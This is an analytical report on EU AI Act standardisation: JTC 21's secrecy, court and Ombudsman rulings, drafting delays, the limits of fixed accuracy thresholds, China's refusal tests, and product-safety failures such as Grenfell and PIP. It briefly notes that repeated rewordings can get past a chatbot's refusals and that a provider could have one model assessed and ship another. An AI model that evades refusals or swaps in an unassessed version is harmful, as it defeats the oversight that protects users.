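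CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. Their committee has a public website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the timetable, but the newsletter says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details.

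Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new policies. The Commission would then publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and consultants would declare their interests. The Commission replied that experts in its own groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

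This is a good argument against copying the whole set of rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. An expert can disclose that she works for an AI company and still help to write the standard. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That might justify protecting the text of drafts, which the national bodies later sell as finished standards, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

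### Public.Resource.Org and the right to read a standard

Even a finished standard used to be hard to read without paying. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, including one on the nitrosamines whose release the toy directive limits. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

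On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling (case C-588/21 P). Its reasoning had three steps:

1. Harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private bodies write them.
2. People must be able to find out what the law is, so that they can check whether companies obey it.
3. There is therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, which outweighs the commercial interests of the bodies that wrote them.

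The case was about a request to see documents. It did not make standards free for anyone to republish, and the Commission does not have to put them online unprompted. Still, Euronews (2024) reported lawyers' view that the ruling would stop national standards bodies from selling these documents for substantial sums. The legal scholar Michael Veale wondered whether the Commission would start to pay for standards, license them or publish them itself.

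In December 2024 ISO and IEC took the Commission to the General Court over a decision to give the public access to standards based on their work. The dispute matters for AI because JTC 21 relies on international texts for part of its programme, such as the logging standard, where ISO and IEC are leading the work.

According to the European Commission, the 2024 judgment does not apply to a standard until the Commission cites the standard, because before then it has no legal effect and so is not part of EU law. On this reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, and anyone can now rely on the judgment to ask the Commission for a copy. They would not be entitled to the earlier drafts or to the minutes of the meetings where the committee argued about them.

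The Commission also argues that it must refuse to release drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This does not follow from the judgment. The Court recognised one overriding public interest, in knowing the law that is in force, but it did not exclude others. It took no position on whether people may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president in April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

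A court may not get to answer it soon, because the EU's access rules cover only documents that an institution holds. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for agendas, minutes and affiliations. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold documents showing affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. A few Commission officials can read the committee's files, but on a platform that belongs to CEN and ISO. The Observatory had already complained to the Ombudsman in July, and it did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

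Veale told Euronews in 2024 that the judgment did nothing about standards on fundamental rights being written "unaccountably and behind closed doors". The Commission's interpretation confirms this, because under it people can read a standard once it applies to them but cannot find out who shaped it while it can still be changed.

### How the Commission checks a draft

If outsiders can't watch the committee, a competent public reviewer becomes more important. The European Commission says seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. The officials attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but cannot vote.

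In many other fields the Commission hires outside consultants to assess finished standards. For the AI Act it decided to use its own staff, with help from the Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which includes these criteria:

- The standard is coherent with EU law.
- It does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
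- It is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources.

The checklist was made for products such as rattles, and some of it fits AI badly. EN 18286 is almost entirely about how a company organises its work, so it cannot satisfy a literal reading of the last criterion. The Commission still cited the standard, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates the company and not the product. The second criterion is also awkward, because the committee cannot make the Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy more specific without interpreting the phrase.

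The Commission used the checklist for a trial run in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed every existing draft. They found three main kinds of fault: the technical requirements were not at the right level of detail, it was unclear how the standards fitted together, and individual drafts had problems with structure and scope. The second fault can be serious even if each draft looks sensible alone. For example, the drafters of two standards might each assume that the other standard covers the testing of a safeguard, so that neither does. ETUC reports that a forum within JTC 21 now looks for such gaps, as well as for overlaps and inconsistent terms.

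The European Commission concluded from this exercise that it has the expertise it needs. The Commission was judging its own staff, but two decisions support its conclusion. Officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation. In 2025 they also reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and identified several improvements it would need before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafters then began what ETUC calls "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". In November 2025 officials announced that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, when mistakes are easier to correct.

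These examples show that the reviewers can recognise a standard with the wrong aim and are willing to send back a weak one. They are weaker evidence that a dozen people can judge every test in a long technical document. The Commission says it must make sure a standard matches the law, but may not interfere with technical content once this is assured. For a standard on bias, officials have to judge the technical content to decide whether the standard matches the law. If a statistical test misses a common form of discrimination, a company could apply it faithfully and still break Article 10.

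The European Commission argues that using its observers as both advisers and assessors catches problems early that would otherwise lead to a rejection or another round of revision at the end. It says such late failures were "a common situation" when it relied on outside consultants, but does not give a rate. However, officials who have spent years helping a committee reach agreement may find it harder than a stranger would to reject the result.

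Rejecting a standard would also be inconvenient for the Commission, which has repeatedly urged CEN and CENELEC to hurry. In February 2026 it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It was not planning to write common specifications, but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. As long as the Commission has no replacement ready, rejecting a late standard leaves companies without a standard to follow. This creates some pressure to accept a mediocre text, or to cite it with a restriction.

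### The Ombudsman's decision of November 2026

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry into how the Commission oversees CEN and CENELEC. The inquiry concerned the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and has no power over CEN or CENELEC, which are private bodies.

Anjinho opened the inquiry in September 2025 with thirteen questions. She asked to inspect the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. In her opening letter, in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not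 responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission now recognised that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, though it still regarded the technical content as the standards bodies' responsibility. It cited its observers, the checklist, the interim review and a requirement in its AI request that CEN and CENELEC report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped different groups to take part. The standards bodies are reporting on their own conduct, but the reports give officials a regular occasion to ask questions.

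In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that its reply had clarified how it monitors the work, but that important transparency issues remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society participation.

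The second reason is the most valuable evidence on whether public bodies can check the standards. Anjinho's team could inspect confidential documents from the Commission, as well as documents and information it had obtained from the standards bodies, so her conclusion carries more weight than the Commission's description of itself. But she was assessing whether the Commission had done its job properly as an administrator. An ombudsman does not test whether a standard would catch a biased hiring tool. When she decided the case, the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard, on quality management, and the standards that involve the hardest choices about people's rights had not yet reached the final review.

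The European Ombudsman was more critical on transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which gives the request more prominence than her decision clearing the Commission. The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can only pass them on to private organisations that set their own rules.

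The Commission has some leverage because it decides what to put in a request for standards and pays part of the system's cost. It could make publishing members' employers and clients a condition of its next request. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would lose a role that gives their standards much of their value. The Commission also proposed a regulation in October 2026 to replace Regulation 1025/2012, and legislators could use it to make such disclosure compulsory for every committee that writes harmonised standards.

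## Whether standards can be written in time and precisely enough

The Commission first requested a full set of AI Act standards by the end of April 2025, fifteen months before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. As of early December 2026, only the standard on quality management is available. The standards for the systems themselves are still drafts, and the draft on risk management lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

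### The record so far

Forecasts of when draft standards would reach public enquiry have repeatedly been too optimistic. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) forecast that drafts would enter enquiry one after another in the summer of 2025, but the first, on quality management, went out on 30 October. In December ETUC expected the enquiry on the draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight to begin on 23 January 2026. It began on 28 May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, which lists the original due date as 12 February 2025.

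The quality management text was the most advanced draft. The working group agreed on it unanimously in October 2025, but the national standards bodies then voted it down in the enquiry because too few of them voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population. They and other readers sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The group met for five days in London in March 2026 to deal with the disputed ones, and the revised text passed a formal vote in June.

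The latest dated steps for the main drafts are as follows:

| Draft | Articles of the AI Act | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Legal effect since October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Enquiry from May 2026; German consultation listed until 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | 12 to 14 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
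| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (originally prEN 18229-2) | 15 | Due to go to the Commission for a check in February 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | Drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Logging, international text (ISO/IEC 24970) | 12 | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | 43 | Planned for enquiry by February 2026; still in development in July |

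The committee has also reorganised some of this work. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, shows logging, transparency and human oversight as three parts that are now separate. The committee has reassigned the number 18229-2 to transparency, and the sheet's selective list of major drafts no longer includes a general draft on accuracy and robustness.

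CEN and CENELEC expect to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and oversight, on 30 May 2027. The second date is three months after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission will probably have to extend it. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to citation. At that speed, companies would have prEN 18229-1 about three months before they need it in December 2027, but the committee has missed earlier dates by more than three months.

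### Why it takes so long

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith calls the committee drafting the standards the largest and most inclusive that anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. A group that size takes a long time to agree. In a separate post, Smith says the Commission asked for standards on subjects where no accepted practice exists, so the drafters have to develop some of the practices that a standard would normally record.

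Standards in EU product law are often late. Before EN 18031 became available for the Radio Equipment Directive in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment of certain cybersecurity duties. The European cement standard has been under revision for more than ten years, and Smith notes that AI is presumably harder to standardise than cement.

A slow standard can also be out of date when it appears. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. Security researchers have catalogued the ways to attack such agents, but their work came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, and the January 2026 working documents did not reflect it. The drafters can still add it after the enquiry, but this would take more time.

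### The fast track of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees all their standards work, tried to speed things up in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September it stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through enquiry. In mid-October it added two exceptional measures, which ETUC describes:

- Small drafting groups of experts who were already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.
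- If a draft won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which include some of the most contested subjects in the programme. A working group normally writes its text by consensus, but here it would comment on a text that a few selected people had finished. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) called this decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition from specialists.

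The leaders of several of the standards wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to reinstate the consensus process. They argued that the new approach broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They were responsible for finishing the drafts, so they probably understood the urgency, but they were also defending their own control over the texts.

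In reply, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* said that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go through the working groups and an open enquiry. The committee's chair, convenors and project leaders then planned how to carry out the decision, taking the concerns into account.

The second measure can delay corrections, because if a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. If the quality management draft had won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could have published it at once and left all 1,288 comments for later. Companies would then have followed a text with known faults, and if the Commission had cited it, following it would have given them a presumption of conformity. Because the draft lost, the committee had to revise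 it before publication.

That revision and the formal vote took about four and a half months, while two and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and the first enquiry. Skipping the vote therefore could not have saved most of the lost time. The small drafting groups rightly targeted the earlier delay, but they have not solved it yet. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and on 21 October all but one were still in development, according to European Parliament Research.

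### Postponing the law

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only once standards and other support were available. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a transition period would then have begun, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for Annex III systems. Until that date, the start of the duties would have depended on how quickly a private committee worked, and a committee with many members from AI companies would have had an incentive to delay.

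Legislators kept the postponement but no longer tied it to the readiness of standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals name late standards as a reason for the postponement and also mention that common specifications, guidance and national authorities were late.

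Supporters of the delay can defend it by pointing to the late standards. Without them, each company would have had to bear the cost of devising its own way to prove compliance. Their argument is strongest for biometric systems, because providers of those systems must use an outside assessor when there are no standards, and the national arrangements for assessment were also late.

The case for waiting for standards is weaker for a firm that sells CV-screening software. It can assess its own tool whether or not a standard exists, and the requirements it must meet have been in the law since 2024. Treating standards as a precondition for the law gives them more importance than the Act does, since they are voluntary.

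When it became clear that the standards would miss their August deadline, experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* saw an opportunity for the Commission to issue common specifications through a more open process. The Commission was not planning to write any. The regulation therefore justifies the delay partly by the absence of specifications that the Commission could have tried to write itself. However, the Commission would have needed many of the same scarce experts and faced the same lack of accepted tests.

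During the sixteen months between the old and new dates for Annex III systems, a job applicant has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, so the European Union's claim that the changes do not reduce the level of protection is hard to accept for that period. Some effects will last longer, because a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties apply can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A CV-screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

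The extra time is useful only if the committee can write standards precise enough to determine whether a system complies. The Commission has not requested any standards for the most capable general-purpose models, so the evidence on precision comes from high-risk systems.

### Why a test for AI is harder than a test for toys

The toy cylinder gives every inspector the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult to achieve with AI because many systems involve chance and can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the random numbers, the hardware and the software versions, but then they are testing the system under conditions its users will never see.

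Tests are also immature. A model can score well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by picking up superficial patterns, but do much worse when the data change slightly. Developers update their models often, so a result may apply to a version no longer in use.

Bisconti and Galisai would therefore have a standard define how much a measured property, such as the error rate, may vary between runs, rather than require identical outputs. They would also require laboratories to report their uncertainty. If the pass mark is 95% accuracy and a system is right exactly 95% of the time in the long run, its score on random samples of 200 cases will usually fall between 92% and 98%, and it will pass only a little more than half of its tests. A standard with a pass mark but no rule on sample size would let a provider repeat the test until its system passed by chance.

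### Robustness and *Lost in Vagueness*

Context is a harder problem than chance because a bigger sample does not help with it. Robustness is an example. Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The article does not define a measure of robustness or set a minimum level.

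*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Robustness generally means that performance stays stable when conditions change. Testing it requires deciding which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

The first choice depends on which mistakes matter. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. The second choice depends on the system's purpose, its data and the type of model. Protection against deliberate manipulation is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

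The paper compares two published studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. Both used the same broad type of neural network, and both measured how well it separated ill from healthy cases before and after a disturbance:

| | Kidney cancer study | Tuberculosis study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microscope slides of tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Disturbance | Six kinds of deliberate attack, such as tiny changes to an image that mislead the model | A change of population, from patients at a Chinese hospital to patients in the United States |
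| What a good result shows | The model resists these manipulations | The model still works on patients unlike those in its training data |

A standard could easily set a single required score for both models, such as a maximum fall of five percentage points. But that limit would certify different things, because the kidney model could resist every attack and still fail at a hospital with different patients, while the tuberculosis model could work well at other hospitals and still be easy to fool.

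Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards alone cannot do what the Commission asked for. The Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of requirements that apply across sectors and are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which they consider hardly feasible. They propose several layers instead:

1. A general standard sets shared principles and terms.
2. Standards for particular fields, such as health care, list the disturbances that matter there, where they come from and how to reduce them.
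3. A public repository links those disturbances to suitable tests, benchmarks and supervised trials. The standards organisations maintain it, and providers can suggest new methods and share their experience.

The paper argues convincingly that one test cannot suit every system. Its criticism of the planned standards is less certain, because the drafts were confidential and it relied on the committee's published work programme. The proposal would also be hard to staff, since JTC 21 has struggled to find enough experts for one layer, and standards for medicine, policing, education and hiring would need many more. The repository could be much faster, but its new methods would only be informative until the next official update. They would carry no presumption of conformity, so a cautious company might stick to the older method in the cited standard.

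### One accuracy figure for two uses

Suppose a standard required every high-risk system to be 95% accurate. Compare its effect on software that looks for tumours in scans and software that sends customers' emails to the right department. (The email sorter would not be high-risk, but it makes the arithmetic clear.) Each handles 1,000 cases, and 50 of the scans show a tumour. Say a misdirected email costs €2 of somebody's time, a false alarm about a scan costs €20 of a doctor's time, and a missed tumour costs €50,000 in later treatment, leaving aside the harm to the patient.

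| System | Errors in 1,000 cases | Accuracy | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | 50 misdirected emails | 95% | €100 |
| Scan reader A | 50 false alarms | 95% | €1,000 |
| Scan reader B | 50 missed tumours | 95% | €2,500,000 |
| Scan reader C | 100 false alarms | 90% | €2,000 |

Scan reader B is useless because it calls every scan healthy, yet it passes, while scan reader C fails despite finding every tumour. Raising the requirement to 99% does not solve the problem, because the email sorter's developer would have to eliminate 40 errors to save €80, while a scan reader could still miss ten tumours at a cost of €500,000.

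A committee could make a standard more precise by setting separate limits for missed tumours and false alarms. But those limits would make sense only for one kind of scan, and perhaps only for one group of patients. Precision therefore requires many narrow standards, and each takes time to write.

### China's numerical thresholds

China has nonetheless set numerical requirements. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are a short framework regulation of 24 articles. TC260, a cybersecurity technical committee under the state's standards administration, provides the details. It published basic security requirements for these services in February 2024, within seven months of the measures taking effect. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has applied since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it gives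 the criteria for the security assessment that many public chatbots need before launch.

The refusal test that Hadfield and Clark describe lets a model answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. Its separate limit on refusing acceptable questions prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. In the 2024 text, the questions to answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, subjects that a nervous company might otherwise block entirely. That text also requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable, and requires at least 90% of the answers to 1,000 test questions to be acceptable.

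A pass shows that the model gave the desired response to most questions in a collection assembled by its own provider. The questions it should refuse mainly concern discriminatory content and content that the state forbids, including challenges to "core socialist values". The refusal test does not measure whether the model's answers are accurate, or how well its refusals hold up against a determined user. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried fourteen rewordings would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one.

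China's example shows that AI standards can contain thresholds and appear quickly, but the task was easier than the European one. The standard covers one type of service, and its refusal test measures one type of failure. The authorities had also already decided what was unacceptable, so the committee did not have to weigh a missed tumour against a false alarm, or one group's job prospects against another's.

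### Fixing the method and leaving the threshold open

European drafters have a reasonable reply to the complaint that their texts are vague. A standard can specify how to test a system, how many cases to use and what to record, and leave the provider, who knows what the system is for, to decide what result is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai favour this division for general standards, with separate documents later setting thresholds for each sector. A medical document could then set the minimum share of ill patients that a system must detect in a test from the general standard.

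CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It gives a process for setting and updating the criteria, with annexes on evidence and on fundamental rights. A provider that has to write down its limit before testing can't quietly move that limit after a bad result, and an inspector can check whether the provider kept to it.

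But the inspector then has no common limit to enforce. Suppose one company decides that its scan reader may miss one tumour in fifty, and another accepts one in ten. Both justify their choice, run the prescribed tests and stay within their limits, so both conform. If the Commission cited the standard for the whole of Article 9, an inspector would have to start by presuming that both companies manage risk adequately. To act against the second company, she would have to show that its limit was wrong, and the standard would contain no figure to support her case.

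A shared test method would at least let a hospital compare the two products' miss rates before buying one. In sectors where no other document sets a limit, the people a system scores or diagnoses would depend on the buyer to make that comparison.

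## When meeting a standard does not achieve what the law is for

A company that allows its scan-reading AI to miss one tumour in ten can conform to the draft risk management standard as fully as one that allows one in fifty. Nobody yet knows how often conformity will hide such differences in real AI systems, because the only cited standard took effect in October 2026 and the duties it supports have not begun. Standards for ordinary products have a longer record, and a few early studies suggest AI has similar problems.

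Much of this record consists of case reports. An investigator who can read a manufacturer's emails and repeat its tests can often establish exactly how a product met a standard and still killed someone. But because nobody opens an inquiry into a standard that works, case reports are poor evidence of how often standards fail.

### Window blinds that kept their cords

A child with a window cord around the neck can lose consciousness within 15 seconds and die in two or three minutes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 209 strangulations and near misses among children aged eight or under in the United States between 2009 and 2021, a count the agency considers a minimum. A hundred of the children died, and some survivors suffered brain damage or paralysis.

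The manufacturers' trade association had published a voluntary safety standard in 1996. Under federal law, the agency must rely on a voluntary standard instead of making a binding rule if compliance would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply. An industry can therefore prevent a binding rule by writing a standard that meets both conditions.

Agency staff had been asking the association for stricter requirements since the mid-1990s. In 2018 the association agreed to them for stock blinds, which factories make before anyone orders them. The operating cord on a stock blind could then be no longer than eight inches (20 cm) unless it was out of a child's reach. A small baby's neck is roughly eight inches around, so a shorter cord cannot go all the way around it.

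The association did not apply this limit to custom blinds, which made up about 44% of units sold. By default, their cords could be up to 40% of the height of the lowered blind, and buyers could usually change the default. Because the cord gets longer as the blind goes up, a 60-inch blind could have a 24-inch cord when lowered and an 84-inch cord when raised.

Other custom blinds had a continuous loop of cord or beads, kept taut by a device that somebody had to fix to the wall. The agency identified 25 deaths involving loops that had no working device. In some of its tests, a probe representing a child's head fitted through the loop even when a compliant device was in place.

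The agency found that custom blinds substantially complied with the standard, so better enforcement would not have removed these cords. Investigators could trace 36 of the 209 incidents to custom blinds, and 31 of those involved operating cords. The agency concluded that the requirements for stock blinds would have prevented all 31.

In November 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission unanimously extended those requirements to custom blinds. The trade association sued, and in September 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The court upheld the finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate but faulted the way the agency had made the rule. The agency had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits, and it had estimated the costs from the prices of stock blinds, which are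 cheaper. It had also given companies only 180 days to comply, although its own staff and industry, in 401 comments, had warned that this was too short.

These were reasonable objections to the rule-making, but the ruling left in place a standard that the regulator had found too weak, even though the court accepted the regulator's evidence for that finding as sufficient. When a law makes a voluntary standard the default, regulators who want to replace it must prove that it is inadequate and also get the replacement through every step of the rule-making procedure.

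The industry meanwhile tightened its own standard. The revised version bans free-hanging operating cords on custom blinds made since 1 June 2024, according to the Window Covering Safety Council's *Revised ANSI/WCMA Window Covering Safety Standard Goes into Effect* (2024). It still permits continuous loops with improved tension devices on some types of blind. The agency had rejected this solution in 2022, partly because buyers can leave the device unattached to the wall.

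Both sides cite the accident record. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* credits the voluntary standard with significantly fewer incidents. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, replies that children continue to die, including a two-year-old in July 2023.

The agency's figures cannot settle this dispute. Reported incidents fell from 48 in 2009 to 9 in 2021, but the recent data are incomplete and the agency warns against reading trends into them. In 31 of the 33 incidents from 2019 to 2021, investigators could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom. The records also don't give the age of the custom blinds, and blinds typically last seven years or more, so some may have predated the version of the standard in force at the time. The stronger evidence against the standard is that the requirement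 that removed the hazard applied only to stock blinds, although custom blinds had the same hazard.

### Grenfell Tower and tests of the wrong thing

Fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, on 14 June 2017 and killed 72 people. When the public inquiry published its final report in September 2024, its chair, Martin Moore-Bick, said the deaths were "all avoidable" (Fortune, *London's Grenfell inferno was 'culmination of decades of failure'*, 2024). The inquiry called the new cladding panels "by far the largest contributor" to the fire (Global Insulation, *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*). Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

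Official guidance at the time accepted panels with a "Class 0" surface for tall buildings. Laboratories assigned this rating after exposing small samples to heat and flame and measuring how the surface behaved. Aluminium protects the core of a flat panel well in such a test, but in a burning building, flames can reach the edges and joints, and the core can melt and catch fire.

The government had evidence of this problem long before the fire. In the early 2000s the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, tested a Class 0 aluminium panel with a polyethylene core on a large wall. Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt* quotes BRE's conclusion that the panel "proved to be one of the worst performing products". In its report, BRE told the government only that the issues needed further consideration, and Class 0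 stayed in the guidance.

A panel's fire safety also depended on how builders attached it. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, they could rivet flat panels to a frame or fold them into boxes, called cassettes, and hang them on hidden rails. The inquiry found the panels on the tower extremely dangerous in cassette form. The manufacturer, Arconic, knew of poor test results but did not give them to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* reports that the BBA then made statements about the panels that Arconic knew were false and misleading.

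Manufacturers tested the insulation behind the panels differently, using the British standard BS 8414. A laboratory builds a section of wall several metres high, lights a large fire at its base and measures how the fire spreads. This test is much closer to a real fire than the Class 0 tests, but its result applies only to the combination of materials in that wall.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed its first such test in February 2014, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*. It passed a second test that spring after adding fire-resistant boards to the wall, but left the boards out of the description it gave customers. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that the inquiry called this a "dishonest scheme". Even an honest pass would have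 been little evidence that the insulation was safe on the tower, because the test wall had cement-based outer panels and the tower's panels had a plastic core.

It is hard to tell how much of the disaster was due to bad tests and how much to dishonesty. The inquiry found that Arconic, Celotex and a third company, Kingspan, had used "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes", according to the International Bar Association. Honest companies would have caused less harm, but a builder who checked only for Class 0 could have chosen a dangerous panel even if nobody had lied to him, because the rating did not measure how the panel would burn on a building.

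The British rules distinguished between the rating and the law's aim. The law required the outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and following the guidance did not prove that they met this requirement. In its first report in 2019, the inquiry found that they had not. By then the distinction was useful mainly to lawyers, because designers and inspectors had relied on ratings and certificates during the refurbishment.

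AI tests can have both weaknesses. A set of clean, standard questions may be as unrepresentative as the flat sample in the laboratory, because real users send confusing or hostile requests. A model's test result, like the insulation's, may depend on filters and instructions that another company removes when it builds the model into its own product. To prevent this, a standard would have to require the provider to test the system in the form people will use, and to retest it after a significant change.

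### PIP breast implants and an assessor who never opened one

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark until 2010. It had permission to use a medical silicone gel, but filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. A British expert group later found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

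This was fraud, so the case tests the assessment, specifically whether a notified body would discover that the product on sale differed from the one in the file. It doesn't show whether the standard for implants was good enough, because a company that secretly changes its ingredients is not following the standard.

The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. It examined the design file and audited the quality system, as the law required. According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, a case brought by a German patient, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant examined.

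PIP could therefore prepare for each visit and show the inspectors a system that looked correct on paper. Invoices for large amounts of industrial silicone or a chemical analysis of a single implant bought from a hospital might have revealed the fraud. French inspectors discovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, and a court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. Legislators then changed the law, and since 2021 the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required notified bodies to audit makers of such devices without notice at least once every five years and to test product samples.

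The AI Act follows the older approach more closely. Where a notified body is involved, it must audit the provider periodically and "may" run further tests on the system during those audits. Most uses in Annex III involve no notified body. Substituting a different product after assessment is also easier with software. A provider could have one version of a model assessed and then send its customers another, deliberately or through a careless update, and its quality management records would look the same.

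### ISO/IEC 42001 and two meanings of risk

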